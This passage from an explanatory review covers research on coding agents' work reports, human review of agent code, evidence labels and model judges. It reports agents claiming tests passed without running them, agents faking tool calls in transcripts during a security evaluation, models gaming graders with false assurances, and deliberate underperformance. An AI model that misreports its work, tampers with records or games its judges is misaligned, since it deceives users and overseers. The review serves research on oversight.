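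In one session that the researchers checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Someone reading only the report could not have distinguished this claim from a true one. The researchers also had a model judge whether claims were supported, but they draw no conclusions from its verdicts because it agreed poorly with human raters.

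The study also raises a problem for developers who compare the summary with the plan. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. For most of these sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much of the report's sequence of action types appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. Reports tended to match the log better when the agent had followed its plan. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55).

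A summary that matches the plan can be poor evidence that the agent followed it. The comparison is coarse because it reduces each report to a few action types. Departing from a plan also did not predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code, so it was not a sign of bad work.

### What people miss when they check

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent and had its code in front of them. The code was correct, contained a fault that the supplied checks caught, or contained a hidden fault that they missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

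Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). The table shows how far they got:

| Step reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed the fault | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults by reading or editing the code directly, without a targeted test.

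Participants most often missed faults because their checks didn't expose them. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five other cases, participants produced output that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant.

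In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved fault, participants rated their confidence that there was none at 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that they had run the tests and the required check, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Developers described the same shortcut to Dhanorkar and colleagues, but in this study the instructions had warned against it.

After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants fixed 51.4% of the hidden faults in the second round, up from 27.8%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but their checks were better targeted and they more often recognised what the output meant. Practice may also have contributed. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the faults and beginners 16.7%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

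Real reviews may go better or worse than those in the study. The tasks were short, and one participant said they tried less hard because nothing important depended on the result. Attention may fade in longer sessions. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and Dizon, 2026) found that software engineers became less mentally engaged as a task progressed, though only four engineers took part, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich.

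Relying on passing tests is also risky because they may never run the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) ran the test suites of projects that had merged agents' pull requests. In 1,664 Python pull requests, the projects' existing tests ran only 27.0% of the lines the agents had changed, and in 64.8% of the requests they ran none. In 213 Java pull requests, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines.

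Agents' test changes increased coverage of the changed code in only 22.5% of 605 Python pull requests that included such changes. These figures come from projects that the researchers could build and measure, so other projects may differ. Still, a developer who reads "all existing tests pass" should ask whether any of those tests run the changed lines.

### When a clearer display raises confidence more than accuracy

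If summaries leave out too much and logs are too long, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with 12 participants each. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites to answer questions and complete tasks, so the results may not carry over directly to code.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, with a written list of the agent's actions and screenshots. Many found it long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate. Only three of the affected participants noticed.

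Several participants asked for more visual help, such as highlighted areas on the screenshots. One participant preferred the text, but more preferred the visual parts of the display. Willison, the developer of Showboat, also prefers visible results. These individual preferences don't show which format exposes more faults.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The full record remained available with all three.

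| Display | Correct judgements when the agent's answer was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 57.1% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52.2% | 62.9% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65.2% | 77.1% | 525 seconds |

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, much like developers who judge code by its plan. Their judgements were most accurate with the specification, but also took the longest. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

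On average, participants liked the full record least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by usefulness for checking put it first. Asking developers which format they prefer may therefore favour one that is pleasant to read over one that helps them find mistakes.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. A green tick marked a completed requirement, a yellow question mark an unknown one, and a red cross a contradicted one. They compared this with the ordinary display:

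| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was two more correct answers out of 48. Participants rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, but when they wrongly accepted one, they were more confident in their mistake. With only 12 participants, all these estimates are uncertain.

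The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand but relied on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". A coding agent's "unit-tested" or "verified" label could have the same effect if readers assume it applies to the whole feature.

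### What merged pull requests can and cannot show

Public code projects offer indirect evidence about reviewers' behaviour. In data from Dipongkor and colleagues, maintainers merged 1,346 of 2,176 agent pull requests with test changes (61.9%) and 1,692 of 2,211 without them (76.5%). This is the opposite of what one might expect if reviewers valued tests in these requests. The study reports these counts but does not analyse the difference.

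Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, compared merge rates separately for five agents, using projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub:

| Agent | Merged without tests | Merged with tests | Median lines changed without tests | Median lines changed with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 72.1% | 183 | 1,736 |
| Codex | 86.2% | 85.2% | 39 | 133 |
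| Copilot | 53.8% | 56.8% | 49 | 323 |
| Cursor | 75.6% | 71.6% | 139 | 852 |
| Devin | 60.6% | 44.1% | 78 | 335 |

For every agent except Devin, the merge rates with and without tests differ by at most about four percentage points. But the requests with tests were much larger, so the two groups aren't comparable. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of small requests and 50% of large ones, whether or not they include tests. If 80% of the requests without tests are small, but only 40% of those with tests are, the merge rates will be 82% without tests and 66% with them. Tests would appear to lower the merge rate by 16 points, although they had no effect.

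Size could also hide a benefit of including tests. If maintainers are reluctant to merge large changes, similar merge rates might mean that the tests made up for the extra size. The type of work also matters, since agents rarely add tests to documentation changes, which maintainers may accept easily.

The two studies also treat open pull requests differently. Haque and colleagues exclude them, while Dipongkor and colleagues count them as not merged. Both studies use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, so they don't provide independent evidence.

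Even a fair comparison would not show what reviewers read, because a reviewer might merge a change after studying its tests or after reading only its title. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as the share for human-written ones. People therefore seem to be reviewing more agent-written code.

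The developer who gave the agent the task does much of this review. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written requests, while 21.5% of human-written requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore receives more or less independent review than human code depending on whether this developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues mention another study that found oversight weakening over time, so the trend is uncertain too.

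### What researchers recommend

These studies recommend changes to how tools present an agent's work, but none tested whether the changes help people find faults. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the report next to the plan and the log, and marking any claimed outcome that the agent took no action to verify. Such a mark would have exposed the "All tests pass" claim in the session where no test ran. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools explain what passing checks establish and point out untested requirements. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest adding the agent's reasoning and proposed tests to the diff display.

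*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, compared the coding agent OpenHands with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that leaves more of the work to the developer. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used a coding agent tried both. With the agent, they solved more tasks correctly and spent about half as much of their own time, but they wanted to understand its output better. The researchers recommend that agents work more transparently, take a balanced amount of initiative and use people's effort well, without singling out a report format.

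### How to test whether graded labels help

None of these studies compares graded evidence labels with plain summaries of the same coding work. The study of the display with ticks, question marks and crosses comes closest, but that display also added links, highlights and a list of assumptions, so the effect of the marks alone can't be separated out.

A direct test would give developers finished work from a coding agent, with the code and the full transcript available. One group would receive a plain summary, such as "All six unit tests of the conversion function pass. I have not tried the export on the live site." The other would receive the same sentences with the labels "unit-tested" and "not checked". Both versions must contain the same facts, or the experiment would measure the benefit of extra information instead of labels.

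The work should include correct features, faults in paths that the report describes as untested, and faults in code that passed its tests. Some labels should be wrong. If an agent labels a feature "run end to end" but the transcript contains no such run, researchers can see whether developers open the transcript or trust the label. Each developer should review several features, with the order and type of report varied between participants.

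Researchers would then record whether developers accepted the work, which faults they found, how long they took, how confident they were and which evidence they opened. They should also count how often developers rejected correct work, because labels that made people suspicious of everything would otherwise look successful. They should give developers feedback only at the end, because participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment got better at finding faults after seeing their first results.

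The experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. If developers find 39% of faults with plain summaries, as in that experiment, and labels raise this to 55%, researchers would need about 150 reviews of faulty work for each type of report to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate assumes that the reviews are independent, so a study in which each developer reviews several features might need more reviews.

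## Who or what can check that an evidence label is right?

Suppose the agent that built the CSV export labels its work "unit-tested" and reports that six tests pass at commit a41c. The label is wrong if the tests never ran or some of them failed. It can also mislead if the tests passed but don't support what the agent concludes from them. A program can usually check whether a test ran and how it ended. It takes judgement to decide whether the result supports the claim, because that depends on what the test covered and under which conditions.

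### Did the check run with the stated result?

A program can check the statement about the six tests by searching the transcript for a test command run after the last edit, then comparing the exit code, number of tests and commit with the report. This doesn't require a language model. Assay's merge gate makes similar comparisons before it admits a change.

In their study of SWE-chat reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims with logged actions. If a claim named a file or a command, their software searched the log for the same text. It accepted a claim such as "I did not modify the config" if no logged action had touched that file. Rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts.

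More specific rules could settle other claims. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log showed only file reads, three edits and commands that display the repository's state. A program that looks for a push command whenever a report mentions a push would have caught this. But a text search can miss a change if the agent runs a script that edits the configuration file and the command doesn't name that file. The log will then appear to support the claim that the agent left the file alone.

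A program could reject some evidence labels, such as "unit-tested" when the transcript contains no successful test command. Higher levels are harder to confirm. A browser call shows that the agent opened a page, but the program also needs the page's address and the running version to tell the live site from a local copy.

These checks assume that the agent can't alter the transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scoring program to inspect their transcripts and had tried ways of tampering with them. The harness therefore has to write the transcript itself and store it out of the agent's reach, as Kainan and Hershman require for their signed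 logs.

### Does the result support the claim?

A program could confirm that the export test passed for a customer name containing a comma. It could not determine whether that result justifies the agent's claim that "customer names export correctly", because names can also contain quotation marks. A colleague who knows the requirements could judge this, but would have to check every claim in every report. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to judge the claims.

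In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave a model the list of unread files and the agent's report, but not the transcript, and used it only to judge whether the report's wording disclosed that the agent had not read those files. This works for file reviews because a program can list the unread files, but it is much harder to list everything that a new feature should do.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

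Yang and colleagues developed FaithDetector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check all kinds of claims in a work report. The detector receives the complete report and the relevant part of the transcript before it. It picks out checkable statements, guided by the four categories of unfaithful claims described earlier, and compares each one with the transcript. It then returns a verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" for each statement, with the passage, the evidence and a reason. The researchers withheld everything that happened after the report, including users' complaints, because a useful detector has to work before anyone has noticed a problem.

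For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and transcripts with only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They then matched the alarms from both methods to claims that human annotators had already labelled, without looking at the labels during the matching. The counts in this table are not published, but they follow from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
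|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims found, out of about 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, out of about 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. It is more informative here than the share of correct verdicts because most of the 2,356 claims were faithful. A detector that labeled every claim faithful would be right 79% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49.

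In report n444, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the simple request turned up nothing clearly unfaithful in the agent's summary of its work.

The detector flagged report n120, the npm install case described earlier, because nobody had looked for the new file afterwards. This was counted as a false alarm, but a team that wanted a separate check of every file would count it as correct, so the detector's score depends partly on the annotators' rules.

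The two annotators also did not work independently, because the second only verified the first one's labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations and the matching may share errors with the detector. They also left out claims that the annotators could not resolve. FaithDetector would have to handle such claims in everyday use, and nobody knows how well it would do.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of FaithDetector helped, because its instructions differed from the simple request in several ways, including the four categories and the required answer format. The categories came from other sessions in the same dataset, so the detector may do worse on private company code.

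### A model that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge most of the claims that their rules could not match, giving it each claim with a list of candidate actions from the log. To test the model, they drew 99 of these claims and judged by hand whether any logged action supported each one, without seeing the model's verdict.

| Judgement by hand | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
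|---|---|---|
| Supported (36 claims) | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported (63 claims) | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted more than half of the claims that the human coder found unsupported. Its agreement with the coder, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers sampled only claims that the rules had left open, and they drew from each of the model's verdict categories. So 37 out of 63 is not an error rate for work reports in general.

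An earlier round of hand coding offered three labels (supported, partial and unsupported), and 77% of the judgements were "partial". Readers learn very little from a label that fits most claims, and any evidence-labelling scheme with a loosely defined middle grade risks this problem.

### When human raters disagree too

VeeReview, the tool by Dautovi and Wu, judges pull requests instead of individual claims. For each of the four pairs in the V-model, it determines whether a pull request contains both the work and a matching check. For example, if a pull request changes how two components communicate, it looks for an integration test. A language model judges three of the pairs, and a fixed rule decides the fourth, which is whether changes to a module have a unit test.

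Two raters independently labelled 25 pull requests, then settled their disagreements together with the first author, who had built VeeReview. The tool matched these final labels in 4% of cases for requirements and acceptance tests, 32% for system tests, 44% for unit tests and 60% for integration tests. Before the study, the researchers had set a target of 80% agreement for every pair.

Agreement between the raters was also low, with a kappa of 0.154 against the required 0.61, so it is unclear how many of their disagreements with VeeReview were VeeReview's mistakes. Human labels can't serve as a reliable standard if the raters interpret the question differently.

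VeeReview's verdicts were also unstable. When Dautovi and Wu ran it three times on 19 pull requests, the verdict on a given pair differed in 25% of comparisons between runs. In a separate comparison, the rule for unit tests always gave the same answer, but it agreed with the human labels in only 44% of cases. The rule can accept an existing test file because its filename resembles that of the changed code, even if the test never runs that code. Similarly, when the model cites a file as evidence, the tool checks that the file exists but not that the test in it covers the change.

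Unlike the lenient model in the 99-claim check, VeeReview was more often too strict than too lenient. Compared with the final labels, it wrongly marked the work and the check as not matching in 30 cases and as matching in 11. Model judges therefore don't all err in the same direction, and a team can't correct for a judge's leniency without first measuring it.

The way a pull request is presented may also influence the verdict. VeeReview found matching checks more often in agents' pull requests than in comparable human ones, by an average of 17.0 percentage points on the three pairs that the model judged but only 6.1 points on the pair that the rule decided. Agents' pull requests also linked to an issue more often (29.7% against 11.6%), which gave the model more to read. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for linked issues, included tests and size, differences of 7 to 11 points remained on the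 model's pairs, but the rule's pair no longer showed a clear difference. This comparison is exploratory, since the rule assesses only unit tests, but it suggests that the model found more matching checks in agents' pull requests partly because they were well presented.

### Confident wording and model judges

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim success after failing a task. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation whose database shows whether the agent did what the customer needed. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of this.

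Advani asked five language models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, and tried five versions of the instructions. He measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not produce a better result.

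Three of the judges were tested for the influence of wording. All three rated failed tasks as more complete when the agent ended with a confident claim than when it admitted the failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this difference is reasonable because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but a confident claim is much weaker evidence of success, since agents make the same claim whether or not they completed the task.

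Four of the five judges did better when Advani removed the closing message, but none became reliable, so the message's wording doesn't explain all of their errors. In AppWorld, a second benchmark where agents operate personal apps through code, the judges saw only the sequence of API requests. Their best AUROC was 0.54, and they tended to label runs with many requests as successful.

Advani also trained small statistical classifiers on the text of the tau2-bench conversations. One of them, set to flag 10% of the conversations, found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best model judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, so he recommends using such classifiers to choose which cases a person should review. When he rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped, for both the classifiers and the judges.

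### Why the results differ so much

The studies asked their models different questions and drew the correct answers from different places:

| Study | Question for the model | What the model receives | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Is this claim faithful to the record? | The report and the preceding transcript | Annotations by the researchers |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Does a logged action support this claim? | The claim and candidate actions | Hand coding of 99 claims |
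| Dautovi and Wu | Does the pull request contain the work and a matching check? | The changed code, description, reviews, CI results and linked issue | Two raters and a joint settlement |
| Advani | Did the agent complete the task? | The conversation or the API requests | The final state of the database or apps, plus the agent's own claim of success or failure |

If an agent fails a task and says so, its report is faithful by Yang and colleagues' standard, but a judge in Advani's study should still mark the task as incomplete. An agent can also do the work correctly and report it wrongly, as did the agent that created four to-do files and then miscounted the total.

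The models also differ. Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and VeeReview used the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, all much older than GPT-6 Astra. A newer model probably helps but isn't enough by itself, since GPT-6 Astra still missed about four in ten unfaithful claims when given the simple request.

A team that wants to use a model to check evidence labels therefore needs to test the model on the team's own reports. Two people can label a sample independently and compare their answers before they look at the model's. If they often disagree about whether a test supports a claim, they need clearer rules before they can measure the model's accuracy. Dautovi and Wu likewise recommend using a validated human reference and having a program decide at least one part of the judgement.

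### Why training may encourage overstatement

Developers train many coding agents through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished, both earn the same reward. Smyth and colleagues point out that a long or tedious task takes much more effort to complete than to claim as complete. A grader may even give a higher score to a report that claims full coverage than to one that admits a gap, in which case training would penalise honesty.

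They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. The reward would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. An agent could have learned to claim completion, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. The remedy in that case would be to train on tasks that agents often can't finish, whereas graders that are too easy to convince need access to the transcript.

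Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. OpenAI's account of o3, described earlier, supports the idea that graders are too easy to convince, but it is the company's own diagnosis.

A model can learn to exploit a judge. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict what a tool would return. During training, it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. The judge was scoring simulated tool output, however, not work reports. Some evaluators are also harder to fool than others. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers containing no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

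Better tests can improve the reward for the task, but that reward does not score the agent's report. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) considers a reward based on tests trustworthy only if passing them means that the agent achieved what the task intended. An agent inspected each training task for unclear instructions and tests that did not fit them. Filtering out poor tasks made the rewards more reliable, according to the paper.

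### Scoring the report apart from the task

Yang and colleagues recommend using the separate task and report scores described earlier for training as well as evaluation, though they have not tested this in training. With a single score, a high mark for the code can hide a false claim about it, and an honest report of failure can look like a bad result. With separate scores, an agent that can't finish the export still earns credit for reporting this accurately.

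*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related idea that OpenAI has tested. In training, the model answers a request and then writes a "confession" that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The confession's reward depends only on honesty and doesn't change the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a trick.

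The post gives an example of how honest confessions could be rewarded more than lies even if the judge is imperfect. In the example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but honesty has the higher expected reward if the judge recognises an honest confession more than half the time. That is plausible because the model can show the judge exactly where it cheated, and the judge only has to check that place.

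Barak and colleagues ran a test with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, such as 12 words and then 18. It learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training in situations unlike those used in training. After training, models that had behaved badly were more likely to admit that their behavior had made them miss an objective. Such admissions appeared to decline in one test, in which models deliberately underperformed, but most of these cases turned out to be borderline because the models admitted that they had given wrong answers but did not admit why.

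These results support a separate reward for honesty, but the confession is separate from the answer, so the user may see only an overstated answer unless the product shows both. The word-count task also involved letter writing rather than coding. Models confessed less reliably when they had been confused than when they had cheated on purpose. An agent can't confess that its new routine discards every database command if it hasn't noticed the problem.

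Another option is to ask for accurate reports in the prompt. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues asked agents how they had scoped their reviews, and most incomplete runs still ended in misleading reports. The study did not include the same tasks without that request, so the request may have helped somewhat. The handoff form in *Knowing When to Stop* did improve reports about obstacles, with the caveats given earlier.

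### What happens if a detector sets the reward

A developer could use a detector like FaithDetector to score reports during training. The detector can identify the false claim and the record that contradicts it, which is more useful feedback than a single score for the whole session. But Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade an imperfect detector.

FaithDetector missed about 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims. If the missed claims share a trait, such as vague wording, using FaithDetector to train agents would reward them for writing more claims like that. An agent that loses points because of a false alarm, for example after reporting a file that npm normally creates, might add pointless checks or stop mentioning true results.

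The confession experiment shows that training against a weak judge doesn't always lead to evasion. That result may not carry over to work reports, because a confession points the judge to the failure, while a detector has to find errors that the agent hasn't mentioned and may not know about. None of the experiments described here trained coding agents on a detector's verdicts about their work reports.

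Such an experiment would need a check that played no part in the training, such as human labels on a fresh sample of reports. If the detector flagged fewer claims after training but people found as many false claims as before, the agents would have learned to avoid detection. The researchers would also have to count omitted results and completed tasks, because an agent can make fewer false claims by reporting or attempting less.
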